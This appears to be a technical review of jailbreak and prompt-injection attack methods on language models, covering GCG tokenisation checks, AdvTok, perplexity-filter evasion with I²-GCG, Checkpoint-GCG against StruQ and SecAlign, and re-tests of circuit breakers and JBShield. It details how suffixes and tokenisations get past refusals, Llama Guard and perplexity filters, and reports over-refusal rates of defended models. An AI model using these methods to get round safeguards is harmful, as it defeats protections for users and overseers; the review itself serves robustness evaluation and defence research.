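GCG usually filters candidates with a round-trip check on the suffix, and Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely used implementation, applies this check by default. Geisler and colleagues report that, in the standard procedure, GCG keeps all the candidates in a step if every one fails the check, so an unreachable suffix can get through even with the filter on.

The larger gap is at the boundaries. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaLLM*, present a toolbox for attacking language models and correct several errors in earlier ones. Earlier tools tokenise the request and the suffix separately and check only the suffix. The new toolbox tokenises the entire conversation at once. A check built on this idea runs as follows:

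1. Before the search starts, tokenise the whole conversation with the starting suffix in place, and record which positions belong to the suffix.
2. For each candidate, decode the suffix into text.
3. Put that text into the user's message with the spacing that the final test will use, and wrap the conversation in the model's own chat template. Include the developer's instructions and the marker that opens the assistant's answer.
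4. Tokenise the resulting string in one pass.
5. Compare it, token by token, with the full sequence that the search is about to score. Discard the candidate if any token differs, even one in the request or the template.
6. Compute the loss for the remaining candidates, and save the complete token sequence of the one that the search keeps.
7. In the final test, submit the text as a user would and compare the model's input with the saved sequence.

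In the starfish example, the candidate's tokens are "Draw, a, star, fish, map, !". Step 4 would instead return "Draw, a, starfish, map" and the merged punctuation, so step 5 would reject the candidate before the search scored it.

An attack can also avoid the problem by scoring text instead of tokens. RAILS, the gradient-free search by Nurlanov and colleagues, can attack several models with different vocabularies at once. It turns each candidate into text, encodes the text with each model's tokeniser, and adds up the losses, giving more weight to models the attack hasn't yet broken. A gradient-based attack can't easily do this, because its gradient is computed over the tokens of one vocabulary. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used in the search, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that long suffixes may overfit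 to one model's attention patterns or tokenisation.

### How much the corrections change

Beyer and colleagues' filter rejected 56.4% of the 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs, and nanoGCG's filter rejected 54.7%. They report this difference of 1.7 percentage points as "2% more" invalid sequences. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that earlier filters had accepted were unreachable. If their filter rejects everything that nanoGCG's does, just under 4% of the candidates that nanoGCG's filter accepted were unreachable on average.

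Both filters rejected more than half of all candidates. At that rate, a GCG step that draws 512 swaps has about 223 left to evaluate, unless it draws replacements. Without a filter, an attack would use much of its computation to evaluate token sequences that typed text can't produce.

Adding the tokenisation filter and several other corrections raised GCG's success rate by "up to 28%" on some models, with the weights, requests and attack algorithm unchanged. Beyer and colleagues do not specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. A starting rate of 40% would rise to 51% in the first case and 68% in the second. The illustrated comparison uses Llama-2-7B and counts a request as broken if the suffix from any step so far has worked. The corrections also cover spacing and end-of-turn tokens, so the gain does not measure the effect of the filter alone. But the increase suggests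 that, on balance, the earlier errors had made the models look more robust than they were.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of token consistency, meaning that the model receives the same tokens at test time as during the search. Their attack, I²-GCG, ensures this. They ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a perplexity filter, using 50 harmful requests, three random seeds and 100 steps per request. In one variant, they stopped matching the tokens and changed nothing else.

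| Version of the attack | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens match | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Tokens do not match | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |

With the mismatch, an evaluator would have reported that the defence was about 91% robust. With matching tokens, robustness is 12%, and it falls below 1% when the attack runs for up to 500 steps. The gap between the two versions is far larger than the variation between seeds. But the experiment covers only one model and one defence, and other parts of I²-GCG also had large effects.

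Chen and colleagues removed the matching altogether, while Beyer and colleagues improved on tools that already checked the suffix. Their results therefore don't conflict, because the filter only slightly changed the number of rejected candidates, but a systematic mismatch can make almost every attack fail. In Chen and colleagues' example, an extra space between the request and the suffix can change the tokens that follow. To match tokens exactly, they had to write separate code for each model's tokenisation.

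### Spaces, end markers, dates and batches

Adding or removing a space can change the tokens, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. An attack may optimise a suffix that directly follows the request, while the test script inserts a space between them. Some templates also trim spaces from the ends of a message, which can remove a space the suffix depended on.

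The target reply has the same problem. If a model normally begins its answers with the token for "Ahoy" without a space, and the target begins with the spaced version, the attack has to make the model produce an unlikely token. nanoGCG can add a space before the target, but this option is off by default, so the user has to find out which version suits the model.

An end-of-turn token marks where a message stops. Beyer and colleagues found incorrect or incomplete versions of these tokens in common model packages, as well as chat templates that differed from the developers' own. With a wrong template, the attack and the test may be consistent with each other but still measure the wrong system, because the model receives conversations in an unfamiliar format. If the tool does not recognise the end-of-turn token, the model may keep generating text after its answer, and the judge may then score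 text that a real user would never see. Wrong settings for the maximum input length can also make a tool cut long conversations in the wrong place.

Some templates insert the current date into the developer's message, so the tokens before the same suffix differ from one day to the next even if the script hasn't changed. To reproduce an old result, the evaluator can fix the date and compare the complete token sequence with the saved one. If the real service updates the date, the evaluator also needs to test the suffix with several dates.

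Errors can arise even when every token is correct. To save time, evaluators often generate answers to several prompts in one batch and pad the shorter prompts to equal length. With greedy decoding, each prompt should get the same answer as it would alone, apart from small rounding effects. Beyer and colleagues found much larger differences with the standard generation function in the Hugging Face library, and wrote a replacement. They counted how many tokens each batched answer shared with the single-prompt answer before the two diverged:

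| Model | Standard function | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 52.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.5 | 45.6 |
| Zephyr-7B R2D2 | 0.5 | 110.0 |

R2D2 is a model adversarially trained to resist jailbreaks. With the standard function, its batched answers usually differed from those generated one at a time, starting at the first token, which is often where a model starts to refuse or comply. Anyone who tests this defence in batches may therefore be judging answers that the model would not give to a single user. The replacement function did slightly worse on Phi-3, and results can still vary a little between types of hardware. An evaluator can check whether batching changed the answers by regenerating a sample of them one at a time.

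### When an attacker may submit tokens directly

Whether an unreachable sequence counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights controls the software around it and can pass in any token sequence, or even vectors that match no token, so a test against such an attacker doesn't need a round-trip check. The check is needed when the simulated attacker is a user of a hosted chat service, who controls only the text of their own messages.

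A white-box attacker isn't always allowed to submit tokens directly. An evaluator may let the attacker read the weights of a hosted system, to account for leaks or later discoveries, and still require the final input to be text. "White-box" describes what the attacker knows, including the gradients, so a report that uses only that term doesn't specify whether the attacker can control the token input.

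Testers need to decide separately how to encode template markers. The text of a marker can become one reserved token or several ordinary ones, depending on how the service encodes users' messages. A tool that tokenises the whole conversation as a single string may turn a marker typed by the attacker into the reserved token. If the real service prevents this, the test gives the attacker an ability that users lack.

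*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of reserved tokens from the effect of a longer input. In each case, an attacker has planted instructions in the output of a tool the model uses. One version encodes the template markers in that output as reserved tokens, and another splits them into ordinary tokens, which adds between 7 and 33 tokens. The extra length alone could change the model's behaviour, so a control version keeps the reserved tokens and splits ordinary text elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. Comparing the control with the split-marker version shows how much the reserved tokens matter.

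### Attacks that change only the tokenisation

Geh and colleagues used unreachable sequences to build an attack called AdvTok. It keeps every character of a harmful request and changes only where the token boundaries fall. A string of n characters has n − 1 places where a boundary can fall, so it has up to 2^(n−1) tokenisations. A ten-letter word has 512 if every piece is in the vocabulary.

AdvTok searches this space in small steps. It measures distance by counting the tokens that a change inserts, ignoring those it removes. Going from "p, enguin" to "peng, uin" inserts two tokens, so the distance is 2. At each step, the attack evaluates all tokenisations at distance 2 from the current one and moves to the one that gives an agreeable target reply the highest probability. The objective is the same as in token forcing, but the attack changes the token boundaries instead of the words. Geh and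 colleagues prove that such steps can connect any two tokenisations of the same string.

StrongREJECT, a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how fully it complied with the harmful request. The results are average scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rather than success rates. AutoDAN is an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve text before and after the request.

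| Input | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with canonical tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GCG | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| AdvTok | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| AutoDAN and AdvTok | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Among the single attacks in the table, AdvTok was the strongest only on Llama 3. On OLMo 2, it was most useful when combined with AutoDAN. The tokenisations also helped requests get past Llama Guard, a separate safety filter that has the same tokeniser as Llama 3. Llama Guard wrongly classed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests as safe with canonical tokens and 16.2% with the tokenisations that AdvTok had found for Llama 3.

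Geh and colleagues suggest that models learn to understand unusual tokenisations during pre-training, which uses a vast amount of text. Safety training uses much less data, so models may understand some unusually tokenised harmful requests that they haven't learned to refuse.

A service can block this attack by accepting only text, because its tokeniser always produces canonical tokens. A service that accepts tokens can block it by decoding and re-encoding them. Geh and colleagues object that this loses information when two tokens spell the same string, as happens with the letter q in Gemma 2. That loss affects legitimate users who need control over tokens, but the re-encoded input is still canonical, so the attack remains blocked. Neither measure protects an open-weight model, whose user can skip the re-encoding.

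Developers can also retokenise prompts to disrupt attacks that use ordinary text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) evaluated retokenisation and paraphrasing as ways to preprocess the input. If the defence splits the prompt into tokens in a new random way each time, an adaptive attack has to look for a suffix that works across many splits.

### Training on random tokenisations

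A developer who can't control the input can train the model to cope with unusual splits. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After training on canonical tokens, it answered 94% of the questions correctly, but only 6.1% when an attacker chose the tokenisation. After training on tokenisations drawn evenly at random from those at a set distance, it still answered 69.6% correctly under attack.

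The method of drawing the splits matters. StochasTok, an earlier method, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones. In an example from Steger and colleagues, it can't split "revolution" into "re, vol, ution", because the first split would need either "revol" or "volution" to be a token, and neither is. Training with StochasTok therefore leaves out some tokenisations that an attacker can use, and it gave less protection. These experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a model would keep refusing harmful requests.

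Wolf and colleagues tested that directly. They trained a copy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct to respond to a randomly tokenised prompt as the original responds to the same prompt with canonical tokens. Only the prompt gets random tokens. If the answers did too, the model would have to predict arbitrary splits as well as words, and its loss could not fall below a certain level:

average token loss ≥ average text loss + average entropy of the random splits

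If each answer had four equally likely tokenisations, the last term would be log 4, or about 1.39. Such a model also learns to output non-canonical tokens. In one version trained on heavily split answers, these made up 42% of the output tokens.

Wolf and colleagues ran a new AdvTok search against each trained model, using 200 harmful requests kept out of training. They also counted how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

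| Training | AdvTok success | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Match the original's output probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Match its internal state at the end of the prompt | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Learn fixed answers and refusals | 2.0% | 23.5% |

Training on fixed answers stopped the attack just as well as training to match the original model, but it more than tripled over-refusal. It also reduced benchmark accuracy the most, though the other methods reduced it somewhat too. On a smaller Llama model, every kind of training increased over-refusal.

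The protection depended on how heavily the training prompts were split and whether they included harmful ones. When Wolf and colleagues matched output probabilities using light splitting, which added 28% more tokens, AdvTok still succeeded on 16.5% of requests. The 2.0% result came from splits that made prompts 3.6 times as long in tokens. Training only on harmless prompts left the success rate at 31.5%, even though it made the model represent retokenised harmful prompts much more like canonical ones.

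Resistance to AdvTok did not guarantee resistance to suffix attacks. BEAST builds a suffix of real tokens, keeping several promising versions at each step. It succeeded more often on two of the three models tested after they were trained to match output probabilities. Training the models to match the internal state at the end of the prompt lowered its success rate on all three. An evaluation that used only AdvTok would not have shown this difference.

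The same weakness can affect a service that accepts only text, because a misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens that are still canonical for what the user typed. Before OLMo was trained on random tokenisations, eight random character changes per request raised its share of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. After training that included harmful prompts, the share was at most 1%, even though the training contained no misspellings. When the training used only harmless prompts, the share rose to 26.5%.

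## Controlled experiments on what makes an attack strong

New attacks usually combine several changes, so readers cannot tell from a higher success rate which change mattered. A controlled experiment switches off one part of the attack at a time and keeps the rest unchanged. Chen and colleagues did this with I²-GCG, an extension of I-GCG that they designed to remove errors from white-box tests, not as a new search method. As in their token-consistency test, they attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter, using 50 AdvBench requests, three seeds and 20-token suffixes.

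### How a perplexity filter decides

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is defined by:

log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), summed over i = 1, …, n

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter computes the perplexity of the user's message and blocks the message if it exceeds a threshold.

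Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a perplexity of 50, and the attacker adds a 20-token gibberish suffix with a perplexity of 20,000. The whole message has a perplexity of √(50 × 20,000) = 1,000, so a threshold of 500 would block it. If the request had 180 tokens, the same suffix would raise the perplexity to only 91, and the message would pass. A windowed filter checks short stretches of the message, such as ten tokens at a time, and blocks it if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

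*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among plain AdvBench requests, so all of those requests passed when they had no suffix. The filters therefore detect odd text rather than harmful intent. Both the plain and windowed filters caught nearly every GCG suffix, but they also blocked about 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively. Google tested a perplexity filter on emails retrieved by its Gemini models and reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks written in readable language. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger the filter.

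Some automated attacks barely change perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples, and perplexity varied so much between examples that any fixed threshold would have misclassified many of them.

### Removing one part at a time

The reference version of I²-GCG runs for 100 steps. At each step it tries 512 single-token swaps, drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and ranks them by loss. One request takes about 11 minutes on an H800 GPU, so 50 requests with three seeds take about 28 hours. Chen and colleagues compared the variants at 100 steps because running every one for 500 would have taken too much GPU time.

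| Version of the attack | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 100 steps | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Search ignores the filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| No warm start | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Swaps chosen with gradients | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Full attack, up to 500 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

Token consistency, discussed in the previous section, mattered about as much as the filter. The parts of the attack depend on each other, so a good starting suffix, for instance, is of little use if the filter blocks everything the search makes from it. The drops therefore can't be read as shares of the attack's success. The three in the table add up to 177 percentage points, more than the starting rate of 88%.

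The full attack failed on one request in 150. It searches for longer than the reference, which always runs to step 100. It also checks the model's complete answers during the search and stops when one succeeds, so the longer search is not the only reason it does better than the reference.

### Searching through a filter that has no gradient

When the search ignored the filter, it found suffixes that worked on the bare model and that the filter then blocked. I²-GCG avoids this by treating the filter and the model as one system:

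F(x) = a refusal if PPL(x) > T, and the model's answer to x otherwise

Perplexity changes smoothly with the embeddings, but the filter's decision flips only when perplexity crosses the threshold T. The decision's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attack cannot use it to find a way past the filter.

The attacker can do without that gradient, because a search of this kind only has to compare candidates, which it can do by running each one through the complete system. In the "Ahoy" example, with a perplexity threshold of 500, one suffix has a loss of 0.7 on the bare model and a perplexity of 2,400. Another has a loss of 2.2 and a perplexity of 310. An attack on the bare model keeps the first suffix because its loss is lower, and that suffix then fails in the final test. An attack on the whole system gets a refusal from the first suffix, so it keeps the second and looks for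 improvements that also pass the filter. However, a refusal doesn't show how far a suffix was from passing. If the starting suffix and all its neighbours fail the filter, the search can't tell which of them is closest to passing, and the attacker needs a different start or access to the perplexity score.

Earlier researchers tried to handle the filter with a second term in the loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_PPL

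The weight α sets how much low perplexity counts in the search relative to the target reply. In the 2023 *Baseline Defenses* experiments, α = 0.1 got almost every suffix past the plain filter but only 20% past the windowed one, and every larger weight tested made the attack ineffective. The paper concluded that the filter remained effective even in a white-box test with the optimisers of the time. However, the formula keeps rewarding lower perplexity after the suffix passes the filter, which leaves fewer good tokens for the attack.

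Later adaptive attacks got past perplexity filters. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a harmless test in which the model must never write the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but an adaptive attack then produced suffixes with perplexity well below that of the natural prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a random search that rejects every candidate the filter would block, and it worked against a windowed filter on Llama 2. These studies used different models, thresholds and budgets, so they don't show how much of the change came from the way each attack handled the filter. Chen and colleagues' ablation isolates a related factor, whether the search takes account of the filter at all, which made a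 difference of 80 percentage points.

### What a warm start carries over

I²-GCG attacks the 50 requests in a fixed order, starting each attack from the suffix produced for the previous request. Only the first attack starts from a standard string. Without these warm starts, every attack starts from that string, and the success rate falls from 88.0% to 36.0%.

Jia and colleagues argue that reusing a suffix works because much of what it has to achieve is the same across requests. Later requests also benefit from the search done for earlier ones. By the fiftieth request, the suffix may contain the results of 5,000 steps, compared with 100 for the variant that starts afresh each time, so some of the 52-point gain may come from the extra computation. The higher figure is still a fair measure of the defence, because an attacker is free to work this way. But two papers can both report 100 steps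 per request even though their searches were very different.

### Do gradients hurt?

The reference version draws replacement tokens at random. When Chen and colleagues instead drew them from the 256 tokens with the best gradients, as GCG does, average success fell to 42.7%, even though this variant computes an additional gradient at every step.

There are reasons to distrust the gradient here. As in the worked GCG step, it is only a local guide to the effect of a full swap, a limitation that *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also points out. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds that the ranking mixes up direction and distance. The predicted fall in the loss is:

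predicted fall = ‖g‖ · ‖e_new − e_old‖ · cos φ

Here g is the gradient, e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and φ is the angle between the swap and the direction of steepest descent. With ‖g‖ = 1, the predicted fall is 1.5 for a token at distance 5 with cos φ = 0.3, but only 1.08 for a token at distance 1.2 with cos φ = 0.9. GCG therefore ranks the first token higher, although that swap is poorly aligned with steepest descent and the prediction is less reliable at that distance.

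This explains why gradients might not help, but a useless ranking should do about as well as random choice, not much worse. To do worse than random, the shortlist must exclude tokens the search needs. A gradient that reflects only the model's loss could cause this by favouring rare tokens that the filter then blocks. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from others.

Results also vary widely across the three seeds. With gradients, success was 42%, 82% and 4%, compared with 90%, 88% and 86% for the reference, so the drops were 48, 6 and 82 points. Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 37 to 53 points for the average drop, but they calculated it by resampling the requests, which does not capture variation between seeds. A rough interval calculated from the three seed differences is 45 ± 95 points, which includes zero. The same calculation gives 80 ± 34 points for ignoring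 the filter and 52 ± 17 for removing the warm start, so the evidence for those two effects is much stronger.

The warm start probably widens the spread between seeds, because a good suffix found early helps every later request in the chain, while a run that never finds one can fail on almost all of them. Without warm starts, the seeds ranged only from 30% to 46%. The gradient comparison therefore rests, in effect, on three chains rather than 150 independent attacks. All three did worse with gradients, so random swaps are a sensible first choice against this filter. Showing that gradients hurt in general would take more seeds and more defences, especially since Geisler and colleagues found the opposite on an undefended Llama 3.

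### The same attack with and without access to the defence

Chen and colleagues then ran the full attack against three more deterministic defences, all of which add text to the prompt. ICD inserts examples of the assistant refusing harmful requests, self-reminder surrounds the user's message with instructions to answer responsibly, and PAT attaches a string of tokens that its developers optimised for safety. None of these needs special treatment, because the attacker can compute the loss with the added text in its usual place.

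In a separate test, the attacker ignored the defence, optimising the suffixes on the undefended model before trying them on the defended one. The table gives measured robustness for both tests, starting with this one.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ICD | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
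| Self-reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| PAT | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |

A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that all four defences work. The *Purple Problem* experiments had a similar result with a safety prompt, which stopped working once the attack optimised its suffix with the prompt in place. The first figures do have a use, since they describe an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and can't experiment with it. (Chen and colleagues' randomised defences behaved differently, and a later section deals with them.)

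The judge in these tests counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of ten standard refusal phrases, so nonsense and harmless evasions count too. Both tests used the same judge, so it is unlikely to explain gaps of 70 to 100 points, but the share of answers that would have helped a criminal could be well below 100%. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, and there were only 50 requests. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the true rate on similar requests could still be as low as about 93%. The component tests used only one model and one defence.

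### Using the model's training history

A warm start can also come from an earlier version of the model. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, originally titled *Alignment Under Pressure*, tested this with an attack called Checkpoint-GCG. Most of their experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. They attacked StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions. The hidden instruction was to print "Hacked", and the attack succeeded if the answer began with that word, so they didn't need a judge.

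Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Checkpoint-GCG first attacks the model as it was before the defence, which is easy. It uses the resulting suffix as the start for an attack on the next selected checkpoint, and continues until it reaches the finished model. Yang and colleagues explain the idea with an approximation for one training step:

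f(s; θ_new) ≈ f(s; θ_old) − η · ∇f · ∇ℓ

Here f is the log-probability of the target reply given suffix s, θ is the model's weights, ℓ is the loss the defence trains on, and η is the size of the training step. Both gradients are taken with respect to θ. A small training step weakens a working suffix only slightly, and a short search can repair it. An attack that starts from the finished model has to overcome the effect of all the steps at once.

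The comparison below used 50 prompts per model. The middle column shows ordinary GCG run on the finished model for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used in total on the same prompt.

| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
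| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Extra computation therefore explains little of the gain against SecAlign. An ordinary warm start, using a suffix that had worked on another prompt, raised GCG's success only from 6% to 16% on the SecAlign version of Llama 3. The attack was much stronger with more intermediate checkpoints. In a test on 20 prompts, it succeeded on all of them with 102 checkpoints, on 90% with 29, and on 20% with 5. The method also raised the success of BEAST, which does not use gradients, from 0% to 80%.

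Yang and colleagues also found a simpler fault in the original evaluations, whose code computed GCG's loss with one prompt template but tested the suffix with another. In their replication, GCG's success rate against StruQ on Mistral was 88%, compared with the 15% originally reported.

Outsiders rarely have a developer's checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues propose the attack mainly as an audit for developers to run before release. But the checkpoints only help the attacker find the suffix, which then works on the finished model without them. The suffix therefore lowers the upper bound on the model's worst-case robustness, however it was found.

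Attackers who lack the intermediate checkpoints can imitate them by mixing the weights from before and after the defence in different proportions, if both sets are public. With 51 such mixtures, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts (90%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 97%). An attacker who can only send prompts may be able to reuse a suffix from a similar model. One suffix that Yang and colleagues optimised on the SecAlign version of Llama 3 worked on 63.9% of prompts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model with an updated defence. Suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it.

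The evidence for jailbreaks is more limited. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests and attacked it with five-token suffixes. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 68% of requests and ordinary GCG on 56%, again counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.50 for Checkpoint-GCG, compared with 0.34 for ordinary GCG. Ordinary GCG had only 500 steps, while Checkpoint-GCG worked through 89 checkpoints, so its longer search could explain some or all of the difference.

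## Re-tests of published defences

Most evaluations of a defence come from the people who built it. When other teams attacked several of these defences with methods adapted to them, success rates often rose from near zero to around half of requests or more. Circuit breakers are a clear first example because the team that re-tested them attacked the same released models with a modified copy of the original code.

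### How circuit breakers redirect harmful states

Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse. Zou and colleagues argue that anyone who gets past the refusal can still get the harmful answer. Their method, representation rerouting, changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They expected the states behind a harmful answer not to depend on which attack was used, so changing those states should also stop future attacks.

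Training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because a request could set off the model's existing refusal instead. The second contains harmless conversations and, for Llama 3, refusals that the model should keep. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training, and each set has its own loss:

L_harmful = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

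L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖

Here h_old is a hidden state in the frozen copy and h_new is the same state in the new model. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the old one was (3, 4). A new state of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96, so the loss is still high, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and no loss. Training therefore turns harmful states away from their old direction, and the second loss keeps harmless states where they were. The loss on harmful states has all the weight at first, and by the end the two losses have equal weight. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

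The original tests covered plain harmful requests and nine attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the attacks and the average over all ten tests. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Test | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
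|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The defence seemed to make the models only slightly less useful. Average benchmark scores fell by less than 1%, and refusals of harmless messages rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. However, Zou and colleagues had chosen the training settings by testing against fixed attack prompts, and none of the attacks in the table was designed for this defence.

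### Three changes to the embedding attack

The embedding-space results made Schwinn and Geisler suspicious, because attacks on image models almost always succeed when nothing limits the change to the input. They altered the attack in three ways, without tuning any of them:

- **Optimiser:** they replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent and kept the step size. The original attack had been very sensitive to that setting.
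- **Starting text:** the original search began from the embeddings of a row of "x" tokens. Models often produced the target opening and then went on writing "x", so the attack had reached its target without getting an answer. Schwinn and Geisler began from a meaningful instruction instead, and used the first one they tried.
- **Number of answers:** they generated an answer after every five steps, 20 per request, and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful.

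| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes added no computation, so the rise of about 42 percentage points on each model came from a better search. The third change gives the attacker more chances. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful about 99% of the time. Someone running an open-weight model can generate 20 answers, so it is fair to count any harmful one as a success for that attacker, but the resulting rate isn't comparable with one based on a single answer.

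Extra answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers would flag at least one in a batch of 20 harmless answers about 46% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful. The model had given other harmful answers to the same request, so the error did not affect the result. They also read 20 answers that the judge had passed as harmless and found three harmful ones. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the judge inflated the ASR.

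Schwinn and Geisler warn that this threat model is unrealistic for closed systems, and Zou and colleagues had described the attack in similar terms when they reported their own results. The re-test therefore refuted the claim for open-weight use and cast doubt on the rest of the evaluation, but it did not show that a person could type a prompt that worked. GCG with the REINFORCE objective, which uses real tokens, later succeeded on 23% of requests against the Llama 3 model, and reaching 100% with text required a different kind of attack.

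### Adapting the prompt to the model

Attackers can also adapt the wording of the prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025, first released in 2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion wrote a prompt template by hand and added a 25-token suffix. They then changed a few of the suffix's tokens at a time at random, keeping each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. This search used no gradients. For harder requests, they started it from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

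The attack succeeded on all 50 test requests against Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and GPT-4o. The Claude models of the time did not reveal their output probabilities, so the random search couldn't run on them directly. A prefilling attack reached 100% there instead. All of these models are now out of date, but the results on R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG, still show why an attack has to fit its target:

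| Attack on R2D2 | ASR |
|---|---|
| Standard template | 8% |
| Standard template, random search and warm start | 12% |
| Template containing an example for the model to imitate | 90% |
| The same, with random search | 100% |

R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts in which a suffix follows a request. More searching in that format achieved little, but a differently structured prompt worked almost immediately. The successful template was less effective on Llama 2, where random search alone reached a 50% success rate and adding the warm start raised it to 100%.

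The highest earlier attack success rate on R2D2 was 61%, from HarmBench's fixed collection of attacks, although that test used different requests and a different judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks can greatly overstate robustness. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 scored the answer 10 out of 10, and they also inspected the answers by hand. They found few false positives except on Claude 2.1, where the rate was about 20%, so the attack success rate for that model is less reliable.

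### JBShield and its replacement

In the 2026 re-test of JBShield, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the choice of loss. JBShield's detector flags a prompt only if its toxicity score and jailbreak score are both high. Derya and Sunar tried several losses against it on 100 requests. When they suppressed only the model's internal refusal signal, the search produced suffixes for 98 requests, but the detector caught almost all of them and only 6 attacks succeeded. Lowering both detector scores with equal weight led to only 14 successes, because token changes that reduced one score tended to raise the other. Lowering only the toxicity score led to 47.

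The final version combined two aims:

L = (strength of the refusal signal) + s²

Here s is the toxicity score. The gradient of s² is 2s, so as the score approaches zero, the squared term influences the search less and the refusal term can guide it more. This attack had the 53.4% success rate, which counts only the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix. Out of all 100 requests, it also succeeded on 47. The large gain came from attacking the right score, and adding the refusal term did not increase the number of broken requests.

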